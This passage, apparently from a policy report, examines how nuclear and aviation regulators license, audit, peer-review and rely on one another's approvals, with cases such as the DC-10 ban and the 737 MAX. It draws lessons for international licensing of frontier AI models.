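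Article 7 requires each state to have national safety rules, a licensing system, inspections and enforcement, and to prohibit anyone from operating a plant without a licence. Article 8 requires the regulator to be separate from organisations that promote nuclear energy. Article 9 gives the licence holder prime responsibility for safety, so a company can't defend an unsafe plant just by pointing to the regulator's approval. The state must make sure that the holder meets this responsibility.

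The technical obligations in the Convention on Nuclear Safety are much less exact than an aircraft's certification basis. Article 18, for example, requires several layers of protection against a release of radioactive material, and technology proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis. It doesn't specify how many layers are enough. Two countries can therefore apply different detailed rules to the same reactor design and both comply.

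For each review meeting, every state must also write a national report telling the other parties how it is carrying out its obligations. The regulator should prepare the report with help from the plants' operators. The timetable in the IAEA's *Introduction to the CNS and Its Associated Rules of Procedure and Guidelines* (2024) requires the report at least seven and a half months before the meeting. Other parties can post written questions until four months before the meeting, and the state should answer them at least one month before it.

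At the meeting, the parties divide into groups to discuss each country's report. Each group agrees on a review of each member, which may identify challenges, suggestions and good practices. The discussions are confidential. Since the seventh meeting, the agency has published national reports within 90 days of each meeting unless the state objects. The only formal public outcome is a summary of the main common issues, which the parties must adopt by consensus.

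### An "incentive" convention

The IAEA calls the treaty an "incentive" convention because it relies on consensus and participation. If a state neglects its obligations, the other parties can ask it difficult questions and raise the same issue at the next meeting, but they can't fine it, suspend its reactors' licences or send inspectors.

Several incentives might still make a government take part seriously. Writing the report forces officials to examine their own system, and a poor performance may embarrass them in front of foreign regulators. Participants also learn from other countries' experience, and a good review can reassure the public at home. These incentives are strongest for a government that cares about its reputation and has the money to fix what its peers find. They have much less effect on a government that has decided to keep a weak regulator.

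The brochure says the convention has improved safety, mainly because countries write reports, ask questions and share good practices. These activities could plausibly improve safety, but describing them does not measure their results, and the agency running the process has an interest in defending it.

The parties have missed even the treaty's clearest deadline, the three-year limit between review meetings. They didn't hold the 2020 meeting because of the COVID-19 pandemic and combined it with the next one in March 2023, about six years after the previous meeting. They had a good reason for the delay, but no outside body could have made them meet sooner. The cycle then resumed, and the tenth meeting took place in Vienna in April 2026, according to Sharjah24's *UAE presents 10th report on nuclear safety at IAEA* (2026).

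A stricter treaty might have attracted fewer countries. A weak AI convention that included every country with a frontier developer would have some value, since it would give regulators a regular occasion to question one another. But it would be a poor basis for accepting another country's approval without further checks.

### Licensing a plant in stages

A nuclear regulator oversees each plant from an empty site until the regulator releases the land from control. It can set "hold points", where the operator must stop work until the regulator agrees it may continue. The IAEA's 2026 draft has the following main stages, which countries can combine or subdivide.

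| Stage | What the regulator looks at | Examples of hold points |
|---|---|---|
| Siting | Earthquakes, floods, other hazards, the local population and evacuation routes | Approval of the site |
| Design | The basic design, accident analyses and barriers against a release | A "freeze" on the design, after which changes need approval |
| Construction | Management, suppliers, a preliminary emergency plan and money for dismantling | The "first stone" or the start of work on nuclear buildings |
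| Commissioning | Results of non-nuclear tests, staff training and operating limits | Fuel loading, the first self-sustaining chain reaction and increases in power |
| Operation | Commissioning results, the final safety analysis and emergency arrangements | Restart after a long shutdown |
| Decommissioning | Management, dismantling plans and waste | Approval of separate phases of the work |

Before the first stage, the regulator can hold early talks with the reactor's designer and the likely operator. The talks can reveal problems while they are still cheap to fix, but they don't authorise anything. The regulator should tell the public that the talks are taking place.

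Construction can start before the design is complete. The regulator may approve or freeze the basic design first, then review parts of the detailed design during construction. If a design has little operating experience, the applicant may have to add features that give it more margin for error. This requirement resembles the FAA's special conditions, although the nuclear regulator can review the design again at several later stages.

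Commissioning shows most clearly why the stages matter. The operator first tests equipment without nuclear material, then loads fuel and starts the reactor at low power. Nuclear testing should normally require its own authorisation, because it introduces radioactive material before the plant has begun routine operation. Frontier AI models could also do harm while their developers are still testing them, in which case a regulator whose first hold point was public release would act too late to prevent that harm.

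Once the plant is running, the operator sorts proposed changes by their importance to safety and sends the significant ones to the regulator for approval. Misclassification is a risk here as it is in aviation, so the regulator should inspect how the operator classifies changes.

Many countries also carry out a broad safety review about every ten years, covering ageing equipment, new evidence and changes in the rules since the last review. Afterwards, the regulator may renew, amend, suspend or revoke the licence. The operator remains responsible after its licence ends, unless the regulator releases it. A comparable rule for AI would keep a developer responsible for securing a model's weights after a country withdraws permission to use the model.

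The applicant should submit an initial decommissioning plan before the first nuclear material arrives, with evidence that money for the work will be available even if the plant closes early. After the plant closes, the regulator oversees the dismantling until the site no longer needs nuclear regulation.

### Reusing another country's work

The IAEA's draft allows some reliance. A country may adapt another country's licensing process, especially for a proven design, and it may certify a standard design before anyone has chosen a site. An applicant could then combine that design with an approved site in a single application to build and operate the plant. This design certification is the closest nuclear equivalent of an aircraft type certificate, but the regulator must still check that the design suits the site.

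A regulator may use information from a foreign regulator to reach a decision, but it should understand the rules behind the foreign finding and take account of local conditions. Regulators with experience of the same design should exchange reviews and inspection results where their agreements allow, but each remains responsible for its own decision.

A nuclear regulator may have no right to inspect a supplier's factory in another country. Under the draft, the regulator would secure access to documents and premises through legally binding arrangements or a licence condition, and would visit jointly with the local regulator where possible. An AI regulator would have a similar problem if a developer kept its model, test records and computers abroad. The regulator could refuse permission until the developer provided access, which would work best in a large market.

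### Binding law in the EU

Nuclear safety rules can be binding without an international body issuing the licences. The EU adopted a nuclear safety directive under the Euratom Treaty in 2009 and strengthened it in 2014. Member states must put the directive into national law, and the European Commission can take a state that fails to do so to the EU's Court of Justice.

The directive requires much the same institutions as the Convention on Nuclear Safety, including a licensing system and an independent regulator. It also sets new plants the objective of preventing accidents and, if one occurs, avoiding early or large releases of radioactive material. Existing plants must use this objective as a reference for reasonably practicable improvements. Parties to the worldwide convention agreed to similar aims in 2015, but their declaration isn't legally binding.

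The directive also requires peer review. At least every ten years, each member state must assess its own framework and regulator and invite foreign experts to examine them. At least every six years, the member states must jointly review a specific technical subject. National regulators still issue every licence, and a state may set stricter requirements than the directive does.

In aviation, by contrast, the EU gave EASA the job of approving aircraft designs, under the same court. A strong legal system makes centralised approval possible, but governments also have to want it. They had more reason to want it for aircraft, which manufacturers sell across the EU, than for reactors, each of which stays in one country and forms part of its energy supply.

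### The case for national licences, and its limits

Much of a reactor's safety depends on its site. A design that is safe on firm ground may need changes in an earthquake zone, and a good emergency plan depends on local roads, hospitals and police. Before issuing an operating licence, the regulator should verify that the authorities outside the plant can carry out that plan. An international body could review the documents, but it could not carry out an evacuation.

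The regulator should also check that the applicant has enough liability insurance or other financial security. Under the main international treaties on nuclear liability, the operator must compensate victims even if it wasn't at fault, and the courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear the claims. A government that may have to deal with the victims and cover costs beyond the operator's insurance will want control over the licence.

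People living near a plant can put pressure on their own government more easily than on an international agency. States are also reluctant to let foreigners decide whether they may run a power station. These arguments for national licensing are as much about politics as about safety, but few states would probably join a licensing system that ignored them.

The objection to national licensing is that radioactive fallout crosses borders, as it did after Chernobyl, but a country can license only the plants on its own territory. A neighbouring country may face some of the danger without receiving any of the electricity, and the licensing government has little electoral reason to give that danger full weight.

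Nuclear law gives the neighbour a few rights, but not a veto. It has a right to be consulted about the site, and it can question the licensing state's national report even if it has no reactors of its own. If a release from an accident may affect other countries, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires the licensing state to tell them what happened, when and where, as the IAEA explains. A companion treaty provides a way to request help.

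Local site conditions are a weaker reason for national licensing of AI models than of nuclear plants, and the objection that risks cross borders is stronger, because the same model can run in many countries with little physical change. Liability and emergency response would still be largely national.

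## What audits and peer reviews show about the quality of national regulators

An authority that plans to rely on a foreign regulator needs evidence that the regulator is competent. The FAA and EASA get some of this evidence by sampling each other's approvals. Most pairs of countries have no such arrangement, so they depend on audits by ICAO, ratings by the FAA or, in nuclear safety, visits by experts from other countries.

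### How ICAO scores a country

ICAO has audited national aviation authorities since 1999 under its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme. Its auditors look for eight "critical elements" of a working oversight system. The first five cover what a state has set up, such as laws, an organisation and trained staff. The other three cover how the state uses these for licensing and certification, continuing surveillance, and dealing with safety problems.

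The audit is essentially a questionnaire, and the edition used from 2022 to 2024 had 790 questions, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. If auditors can't get enough evidence that the state complies, they record a finding and mark the question unsatisfactory. The state's "effective implementation" score is the percentage of applicable questions marked satisfactory.

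Every audit question has the same weight in the overall score, so a gap in training records can lower a state's score as much as a failure to act on a known hazard. ICAO calculates a separate score for "priority" questions, which have a significant effect on operational safety. This priority score is probably a better guide to danger than the overall score.

The score excludes questions that don't apply to a state, and ICAO's example is aircraft design and manufacturing. A country with no aircraft industry can therefore score very well without anyone having assessed whether it could certify an airliner. An authority deciding whether to rely on a foreign type certificate would need to look at the answers on design, if there are any.

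Across 159 states, the average score in ICAO's audits of national aviation regulators rose slowly, from 62.5% in 2014 to 68.7% at the end of 2024. In July 2026, ICAO reported that the global average had reached 69% in 2025.

| Critical element, average score at end of 2024 | World | Europe and North Atlantic | Western and Central Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 78% | 85% | 83% |
| Detailed regulations | 75% | 77% | 78% |
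| Organisation and functions | 73% | 78% | 71% |
| Qualified technical staff | 63% | 67% | 61% |
| Technical guidance and tools | 72% | 77% | 66% |
| Licensing and certification | 74% | 83% | 58% |
| Surveillance | 63% | 77% | 48% |
| Resolving safety issues | 57% | 70% | 36% |

The two regions have almost equally good laws, but the African one scores about half as well on resolving safety issues. Hiring inspectors and confronting a national airline are harder than copying another country's rules. Judging regulators by their legislation would therefore miss most of the difference between them. The same would probably be true of AI regulators, since a government could adopt a template law long before it had anyone able to test a frontier model.

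Airworthiness has the highest world average of any subject, at 82.5%, and accident investigation has the lowest, at 56.1%. The airworthiness score is fairly encouraging for reliance on design approvals, although it also covers the maintenance and condition of individual aircraft.

ICAO also publishes "significant safety concerns" about particular states. ICAO's *USOAP Results* explains that a concern means the state's oversight is too weak to ensure that it carries out the relevant ICAO standards. It doesn't necessarily mean that a given airline, aircraft or airport is unsafe. ICAO gives the detailed findings to all its members, and each decides what to do about them.

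### Scores that go out of date

ICAO can't afford to audit each country often. *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* (Jackson, 2021), prepared for ICAO's own oversight office, found the audit programme's procedures well designed. However, ICAO's last audit or similar check was more than ten years old for 11% of states and between five and ten years old for another 23%. The report concluded that these gaps put the accuracy of states' audit scores in doubt.

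The age of an ICAO audit score probably matters a good deal, because scores change a lot between audits. Among states with more than one audit between 2014 and 2024, 50 results rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. ICAO treats the net gain of about 5 points as a sign that the programme works. The size of the individual changes matters more to a foreign authority looking at an old score. A regulator that scored 75% a decade ago might now score 60% or 95%.

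Scores can also be too low. After an audit, a state writes a plan to correct each finding, but its score improves only once ICAO has verified the correction. In June 2021, 36,407 plans were open. ICAO had never assessed 17% of them, and states had updated another 42% since ICAO's last assessment. States considered 30% of the open plans complete. ICAO's regional offices told Jackson that states became frustrated when their work did not promptly change their scores.

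Money is part of the reason. From 2017 to 2019, ICAO's regular budget covered only 65% of the programme's non-staff costs, and the programme relied on experts lent by member states for some of its core work. An international body that audited AI regulators would need scarcer experts and probably have to repeat its audits more often.

The backlog remains. In 2025 ICAO carried out 20 audits and other activities, identified 2,862 findings and closed 985, according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026). The closed findings may date from earlier years, so these figures don't give a closure rate. States postponed seven activities. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the programme in 2026, wants to explore time limits on old audit results, but ICAO has made no decision. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited six countries, including Somalia and Yemen.

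Some scores have risen sharply in recent years. Nigeria's rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% after a visit in April 2026, Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reported. The 2026 visit was a "validation mission", in which ICAO checks whether a state has corrected earlier findings. Such a mission is good at detecting improvement, but it doesn't repeat the whole audit and could miss a decline in areas it doesn't check.

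Oman's ICAO audit score rose from 60.47% in 2020 to 95.95%, moving it from 133rd place to fifth, according to Oman Observer's *Oman ranked 5th globally for implementing air safety measures*. National pride in such rankings gives governments an incentive to fix problems, and ICAO has few other incentives to offer. It may also encourage them to prepare for the questionnaire rather than for the hazards it is meant to cover.

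### The FAA's ratings and what they cost airlines

The United States runs its own checks on foreign regulators through the International Aviation Safety Assessment programme. When a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States, the Department of Transportation asks the FAA to evaluate the regulator in the airline's home country. FAA staff normally visit the country and judge whether the regulator meets ICAO's standards for overseeing airlines.

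The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* defines only two ratings for national regulators. Category 1 means the regulator licenses and oversees airlines in line with ICAO standards, and Category 2 means it does not. A single serious deficiency, such as missing regulations, can put a country in Category 2. The FAA used to distinguish "conditional" from "unacceptable" regulators but merged the two in 2000.

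Airlines from Category 1 countries can fly to the United States and make code-share agreements, under which an American airline sells seats on their flights. If a country falls to Category 2, its airlines can keep their existing US routes but can't add new ones. Flight Safety Foundation reported that the FAA reassessed Costa Rica in October 2018 and then downgraded it from Category 1, where it had been since 1996. Costa Rican airlines could then no longer add US routes because of their regulator's failings, regardless of their own safety records.

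This gives a government a commercial reason to improve its regulator, which an ICAO score alone doesn't. The pressure depends on the size of the American market and affects only countries whose airlines want access to it. In 2013 the FAA removed inactive countries from the list, meaning those that had gone four years without flights to the United States or code-shares and had little contact with the FAA.

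Letting airlines keep their existing routes is a compromise. A regulator too weak to supervise new routes is presumably also too weak to supervise the old ones, but cancelling those would strand passengers and provoke a larger dispute. Authorities that wanted to downgrade a foreign AI regulator would face the same choice over models already in use.

The FAA's rating covers how a country supervises its airlines and does not measure its ability to certify a new aircraft. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2025), a list of ratings from April that year, places China in Category 1. The FAA had still wanted separate evidence before relying on China's examination of an airliner design.

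### Whether good scores go with fewer accidents

All these audits measure what regulators have in place and what they do. Their value as evidence depends on whether countries with better audit results have safer flying, and several studies suggest they do.

Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that member states with higher compliance with ICAO standards had lower airline fatality rates. The result remained statistically significant regardless of a state's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events that cluster unevenly, and again found a relationship between compliance and fatalities. They also found that fatality rates were associated with GDP and population.

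ICAO has reported a similar pattern. Flight Safety Foundation (2007) described a statistical analysis that linked regional accident rates to poor results in licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety problems. ICAO told a conference in 2010 that audit scores correlated with accident rates. A foreign authority can't use these correlations to work out how much safer a country becomes for each ten points it gains in an audit.

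The most obvious alternative explanation is wealth. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimated passengers' risk of death per flight for 2000 to 2007. Taipei Times (2010) reported that the risk was about 1 in 14 million in rich countries, 1 in 2 million in emerging ones such as India and Brazil, and 1 in 800,000 in the least developed. The worldwide average was about 1 in 3 million, but Barnett (2010) warned in *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records* that this average described few if any actual countries.

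A rich country can afford better airports, newer aircraft and more inspectors, so its wealth could produce both a high score and a low accident rate. Spence found that higher scores go with lower accident rates regardless of wealth, which weakens this explanation, but a country's total income is a crude measure of what it spends on aviation. Traffic is another confounder. ICAO's *State of Global Aviation Safety* (2011) shows that countries with more flights tend to have higher scores, perhaps because busy authorities get more money and practice.

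Accidents are also too rare to be a reliable measure of most individual regulators. In 2010 Oceania had five accidents in about 1.05 million departures, or 4.8 per million. One more accident would have raised that rate to 5.7, while one more in Asia, which had over seven times the traffic, would have added about 0.1 to Asia's rate. The number of deaths varies even more erratically. Worldwide, fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because a single crash killed 260 people.

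In its broadest argument for its audits, ICAO compares the number of fatal accidents since the audits began in 1999 with the number it would expect if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level of the previous 25 years. The actual number is well below the projection. But aircraft, navigation and training also improved over the same period, as ICAO partly acknowledges, and there is no group of unaudited countries large enough for a comparison.

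The airline association IATA found that weak state oversight was one of the most common contributing factors in commercial accidents over the five years before its 2017 safety report, according to Flight Safety Foundation. This makes it more plausible that weak oversight helps cause accidents, but a count of accidents leaves out the many flights under weak regulators that land safely.

Good oversight probably reduces accidents, and audit scores probably reflect some of its quality. The evidence on design certification is much weaker. Most countries' airlines fly aircraft that another country certified, so a national accident rate mainly reflects local operations, maintenance and air traffic control. None of these studies isolates how well an authority examines a new design, which is the skill validation depends on.

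### The FAA's shadow evaluation of China's regulator

The FAA tested that skill more directly when the Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) was certifying the ARJ21, a regional jet made by the state-owned company Comac. FAA specialists followed the CAAC's work in a "shadow" evaluation to assess its ability to certify an airliner to standards like the FAA's own. This evaluation did not certify the aircraft for the American market.

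Unlike a questionnaire, a shadow evaluation lets observers see whether the authority's engineers understand a test, notice a bad assumption and keep to their standards when a prestigious national project is late. But it is expensive and covers only one project, and the engineers may behave differently because they know foreigners are watching.

The CAAC issued the type certificate in December 2014, and the ARJ21 entered airline service in 2016 without an American certificate. In October 2017 the FAA and CAAC signed new procedures for using each other's airworthiness approvals, including design approvals, which recognized Chinese designs much more broadly than earlier arrangements had. The shadow evaluation probably helped, because without seeing how the CAAC handled an airliner, the FAA would have had little basis for the wider agreement. But the agreement also followed years of other technical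 contact and suited both countries' manufacturers, so it's hard to say how much the evaluation contributed.

The new procedures allowed Chinese airliners to seek validation but did not guarantee that any would pass. Comac also had little commercial need for an American certificate while Chinese airlines were buying the ARJ21. The aircraft's absence from the American market is therefore poor evidence that the FAA found the Chinese authority incompetent.

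Still, two strategic rivals let one regulator watch the other at work for years. The equivalent for frontier AI would be American officials observing a Chinese evaluation of a Chinese model, or the reverse. That would be harder to arrange, because details of how a model works and where its safeguards fail could help a competitor or an attacker. The observers might have to watch the evaluators test an older model instead, which would reveal less about how they handle a new one.

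### Nuclear peer review by invitation

The IAEA reviews nuclear regulators through its Integrated Regulatory Review Service when their countries request it. The host regulator first assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards. A team of IAEA staff and senior regulators from other countries then spends about two weeks interviewing officials, reading documents and watching inspections. The country does not receive a score. The IAEA has run more than 100 of these missions since 2006, including follow-ups.

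The team's report contains "recommendations", where the country falls short of an IAEA requirement, and "suggestions" for doing things better. It also lists good practices that other countries might copy. Most host countries agree to have the report published. The country is expected to invite a follow-up mission a few years later to decide which of the earlier recommendations and suggestions can be closed.

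A high closure rate can overstate how many recommendations countries have carried out. A follow-up team may close a recommendation because the work is finished, or because it has seen progress and is confident that the country will finish. Closing early is reasonable when a new law is waiting for a parliamentary vote, but the vote may never happen. Countries that invite a follow-up are also likely to be the ones with progress to show, so their results probably overstate how often regulators in general act on advice.

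The IAEA's 2007 review of Japan shows how diplomatic language can understate a problem. Japan's nuclear safety agency was then part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The IAEA team considered the agency effectively independent of the ministry's energy department and suggested that the law could reflect this more clearly. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan abolished the agency and set up a regulator outside the ministry. The team had examined the agency's independence, but its report would have given a foreign government little reason to worry. One failure among so many missions doesn't prove that the reviews are generally too soft, but accidents are so rare that other soft reviews could easily go unnoticed.

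When peer reviews happen only by invitation, a government with something to hide can avoid them by not inviting anyone. EU law reduces this problem by making such reviews compulsory for member states. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers more countries, but some parties have submitted their reports late or not at all, and some have not attended review meetings. A missing report does little harm unless the country has reactors.

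The parties can hold extraordinary meetings in response to events, as they did in August 2012 to discuss what they had learned from Fukushima. But outsiders can't easily use the meetings to judge a particular regulator, because the discussions of each country are confidential.

Defenders of the nuclear approach argue that regulators are more candid when a visit is voluntary and can't lead to punishment. Under the FAA's ratings, by contrast, an official has good reason to say less, because an admission could stop the national airline from opening new routes. A visiting expert may also give blunter advice in private than in a published report. The argument is plausible but difficult to test because the advice is confidential.

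Candid criticism is most useful to a regulator that wants to improve. A foreign authority deciding whether to rely on that regulator also needs to know about its failings, but may not learn of them from a confidential discussion or a politely worded report. AI regulators could hold frank peer reviews in private and separately require any authority that wants others to rely on its examinations to let them observe some of its work. An authority that refused could still license models for its own territory, but its partners would have to examine those models themselves.

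## What accidents and political disputes show about relying on foreign approvals

Audits give an authority reason to trust a foreign regulator before anything goes wrong. After a crash or during a political dispute, the authority has to decide, often within days and with little evidence, whether it still trusts that regulator.

### The DC-10 and the limits on banning foreign aircraft

On May 25, 1979, an engine and the pylon holding it tore off the wing of an American Airlines DC-10 as it took off from Chicago. All 271 people on board died. The FAA ordered inspections of American DC-10s, then more thorough ones, and inspectors kept finding cracks, including some the first round had missed. On June 6, the FAA suspended the aircraft's type certificate, and later that day it banned foreign-registered DC-10s from American airspace.

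European authorities at first followed the FAA and suspended the airworthiness certificates of their own DC-10s. But investigators had already linked a pattern of cracks to a maintenance shortcut in which some mechanics used a forklift to remove the engine and pylon as one unit, instead of taking the engine off first as the manufacturer recommended. The Europeans drew up a special inspection and maintenance programme. Representatives of 14 countries and 13 airlines approved it at a meeting in Zurich on June 18, which three FAA officials observed. Britain let its DC-10s fly again the next day, and other European countries did the same. The FAA kept these aircraft out of the United States until July 13, when it lifted its suspension of the type certificate.

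The importing countries had therefore regained confidence in an American design before the Americans did. Britain had some basis for its own judgement, because its authority had treated the FAA's certification as a useful starting point, asked for further evidence on subjects such as metal fatigue, and used test data from the manufacturer that the FAA had not required.

Several foreign airlines sued, and in *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981) the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the ban was illegal. It held that Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, which makes states recognise one another's airworthiness certificates, applies directly in American courts. A country may reject another's certificate only if the issuing country did not observe ICAO's minimum standards. The FAA had never alleged such a failure. The judges accepted that this accusation is diplomatically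 sensitive, but said that a government must make it if it wants to reject a certificate on that ground.

The FAA also cited Article 9, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency. The court read this as a power to keep out all aircraft when conditions on the ground make entry dangerous or intrusive, so it did not cover doubts about one aircraft model.

The court didn't rule on the FAA's argument that foreign certificates lost their basis once the agency suspended the original type certificate, because nothing in the record showed that the foreign authorities had based their certificates on the American one. A country that had adopted the FAA's findings might have had a weaker case. An importing authority that does some of its own technical work may therefore gain legal independence as well as knowledge.

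The ruling does not stop the United States from grounding aircraft on its own register, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow it. The ban had lasted only five weeks, so the ruling came too late to help passengers or airlines. If an AI treaty copied Article 33, a country could refuse a foreign model only by showing that the examining authority had fallen below an agreed minimum standard. A low minimum would leave importing countries with little protection, at least until they could amend the treaty.

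### How the 737 MAX got through

Boeing applied in June 2012 to certify the 737 MAX 8 as a change to the existing 737 rather than as a new type, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. The aircraft had new engines and software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In the original version, one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, and the software could push the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it. The FAA later listed these two problems as the first safety issues in its review of Boeing's fixes. MCAS played a central role in the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, which together killed 346 people.

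The FAA then invited foreign regulators to examine its work. A former head of the US accident investigation board chaired the team, which included people from the FAA, NASA and nine other authorities, among them EASA and China's CAAC. The team's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), is the best account of what the FAA delegated and what it failed to notice.

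The FAA had authorised Boeing employees to make a high percentage of the approvals and findings of compliance on its behalf. The reviewers did not object to the delegation itself, since most aviation authorities delegate work to industry. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing also had to certify the parts of the design that the FAA had not delegated, and it may have had too few specialists for both jobs. Some of the office's engineers had limited knowledge of key technical aspects of the aircraft. The reviewers also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

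As a result, the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. This was partly because MCAS changed during certification. Boeing first designed it for certain high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive. Some of the certification documents did not reflect these changes. Boeing's safety analysis also assumed that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls, but the crews in the two accidents did not respond as expected.

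The FAA group that set pilot training requirements knew even less, because the draft operating manual no longer mentioned MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived this group about the software. A jury later acquitted the only employee prosecutors charged.

Foreign validators were further removed from Boeing's engineers than the FAA was. EASA issued its own approval within weeks of the FAA's. It later said that Boeing had not presented MCAS as critical to safety, and that it had therefore not given the function close attention. Brazil's regulator did list MCAS among the differences that pilots should learn about, so its existence was not a complete secret. But disclosing that MCAS existed was not the same as telling foreign authorities that a single bad sensor could make the software repeatedly push the nose down.

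A serious weakness of limited validation is that if the manufacturer and the certificating authority underestimate a function's risk, the importing authority will probably leave that function off its work plan. Its review is therefore least useful for catching errors that the certificating authority doesn't know about. An importing AI regulator would have the same problem if it relied on the developer's own summary to choose which dangerous capabilities to test.

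The MAX also exposed a gap in the rules for derivative aircraft. Some of the requirements it had to meet dated from the original 737's certification in 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had followed the rules on changed products, which worked well for separate changes but did not deal adequately with the combined effects of many changes or with how the crew would cope with them. An outside auditor who checked only whether the FAA had followed its procedures might have found little wrong on this point.

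### Three days in March 2019

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered new instructions for pilots, and other authorities let the aircraft keep flying. After the Ethiopian Airlines crash on March 10, 2019, the authorities no longer agreed that it should keep flying.

| Date | Restrictions on the 737 MAX | The FAA's position |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | China and Indonesia ground their airlines' aircraft | Tells other authorities that the aircraft is still airworthy |
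| March 12 | Singapore, Australia, the UK and several other European countries act, followed by EASA for the whole EU | Sees no basis for a grounding |
| March 13 | Canada acts, followed by the United States | Grounds the aircraft |

China, whose airlines had about a quarter of the aircraft then in service, acted before anyone had established the cause of the crash. The FAA wanted data linking the two accidents before acting. Canada and then the United States acted after satellite tracking showed similarities between the two flights, and the FAA also cited evidence from the crash site.

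The disagreement was mostly about the burden of proof. Two new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months, each soon after take-off. China thought this was enough reason to stop flights until someone could show that the aircraft was safe. The FAA, which had approved the design, wanted evidence of a common fault first. Pride may have influenced the FAA, but the agency also had the most experience with the aircraft and could point to many uneventful flights.

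Several countries also closed their airspace to foreign-registered MAX aircraft, a kind of ban that the D.C. Circuit had ruled illegal for the United States in 1981. The legality of these bans mattered little in practice by March 13, because few authorities still wanted to let the aircraft fly.

Importing authorities could act without the FAA's consent and without proving that its original approval was wrong. They may have been slow to find the problem in MCAS, but once they had doubts they could do so within a day.

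### One aircraft, three return dates

In April 2019, EASA set four conditions for letting the MAX fly again. It would approve Boeing's design changes itself, without delegating that work to the FAA, and it would review the design more broadly. It also required a sufficient understanding of both accidents and adequate crew training. The first two conditions departed sharply from normal practice under the bilateral agreement.

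Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared readings from two sensors, activated only once per event and could not overpower the pilots. EASA's own pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. The authorities then decided separately.

| Authority | Suspended flights | Allowed the aircraft to return |
|---|---|---|
| FAA | March 13, 2019 | November 18, 2020 |
| EASA | March 12, 2019 | January 27, 2021 |
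| China's CAAC | March 11, 2019 | December 2, 2021 |

EASA required the same physical changes as the FAA but set some different operating conditions. It allowed pilots to pull a circuit breaker to silence a false stall warning, and temporarily barred some high-precision landing approaches. It also got Boeing to commit to developing another source of data on the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, as a check on the two sensors.

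The European approval came ten weeks after the American one. This added little to the twenty-month grounding because EASA had done much of its work at the same time as the FAA. A second examination doesn't have to double the time to approval if the second examiner starts early and has access to the same data.

China took just over a year longer than the FAA to approve the aircraft's return, and no Chinese airline carried passengers on one again until January 2023. The CAAC had asked for approved design changes, full crew training and clear conclusions about the accidents. But the pandemic had reduced the need for aircraft, and China and the United States were in a trade dispute. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from safety concerns. The same problem arises whenever a country with political reasons to refuse a product also has plausible technical ones.

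EASA's request for another source of data eventually had effects outside Europe. In 2022 the US Congress tied a similar improvement for the whole MAX fleet to certification of the largest model, the MAX 10, which has what Boeing (2026) calls an enhanced angle-of-attack system. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the model's approval on October 20, 2026, triggered new safety requirements for the rest of the fleet. A foreign validator can therefore improve a product for everyone, although in this case it took more than five years.

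### How validation of Boeing's later aircraft changed

AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the multinational review a blow to the FAA's long-standing position as the leading regulator. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. EASA decided to look more closely at such systems on American aircraft, even where it would previously have relied on the FAA.

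The remaining MAX models went through this stricter process. The FAA made Boeing change the engine anti-icing system on the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, according to aero.de's *Boeing erhält FAA-Zulassung für 737 MAX 7* (2026). That June, EASA's director had said that few hurdles remained for the two models. The FAA's deputy administrator expected EASA to validate each model when the FAA certified it or very soon afterwards, according to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La certification des 737 MAX 7 et 10 par la FAA* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report.

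Near-simultaneous approval by the FAA and EASA would suggest that they had settled their differences during the examination. The timing would not show how closely EASA had looked, because EASA had also approved the first MAX within weeks of the FAA. The hours EASA spent on the examination and the technical issues it raised would be better evidence.

In July 2026 the FAA also restored Boeing's delegated authority to certify the airworthiness of individual finished 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, as Guillot (2026) reported in *La FAA rend à Boeing l'autorité de certifier la navigabilité*. This authority does not cover the approval of new designs.

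The much larger 777X shows more clearly how the relationship changed. In January 2021 Boeing postponed the plane's first delivery to late 2023, citing in part an updated assessment of global certification requirements. After discussions with regulators, it also decided to change the electronics that control the aircraft's moving surfaces. Before the MAX accidents, Boeing could reasonably expect foreign authorities to accept most of what satisfied the FAA. After them, it had to plan for those authorities' separate demands while still finishing the design.

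The 777X was still uncertified in late 2026. It had entered a new phase of FAA flight testing a few months earlier, according to aero.de's *777X-Zulassung in entscheidender Phase* (2026). This phase makes up the largest part of the remaining test flights with the FAA and covers avionics, stability and control, and how crews interact with the aircraft. The head of the FAA said at the time that certification would "hopefully" come early in 2027, when Boeing also planned to start deliveries, about seven years late.

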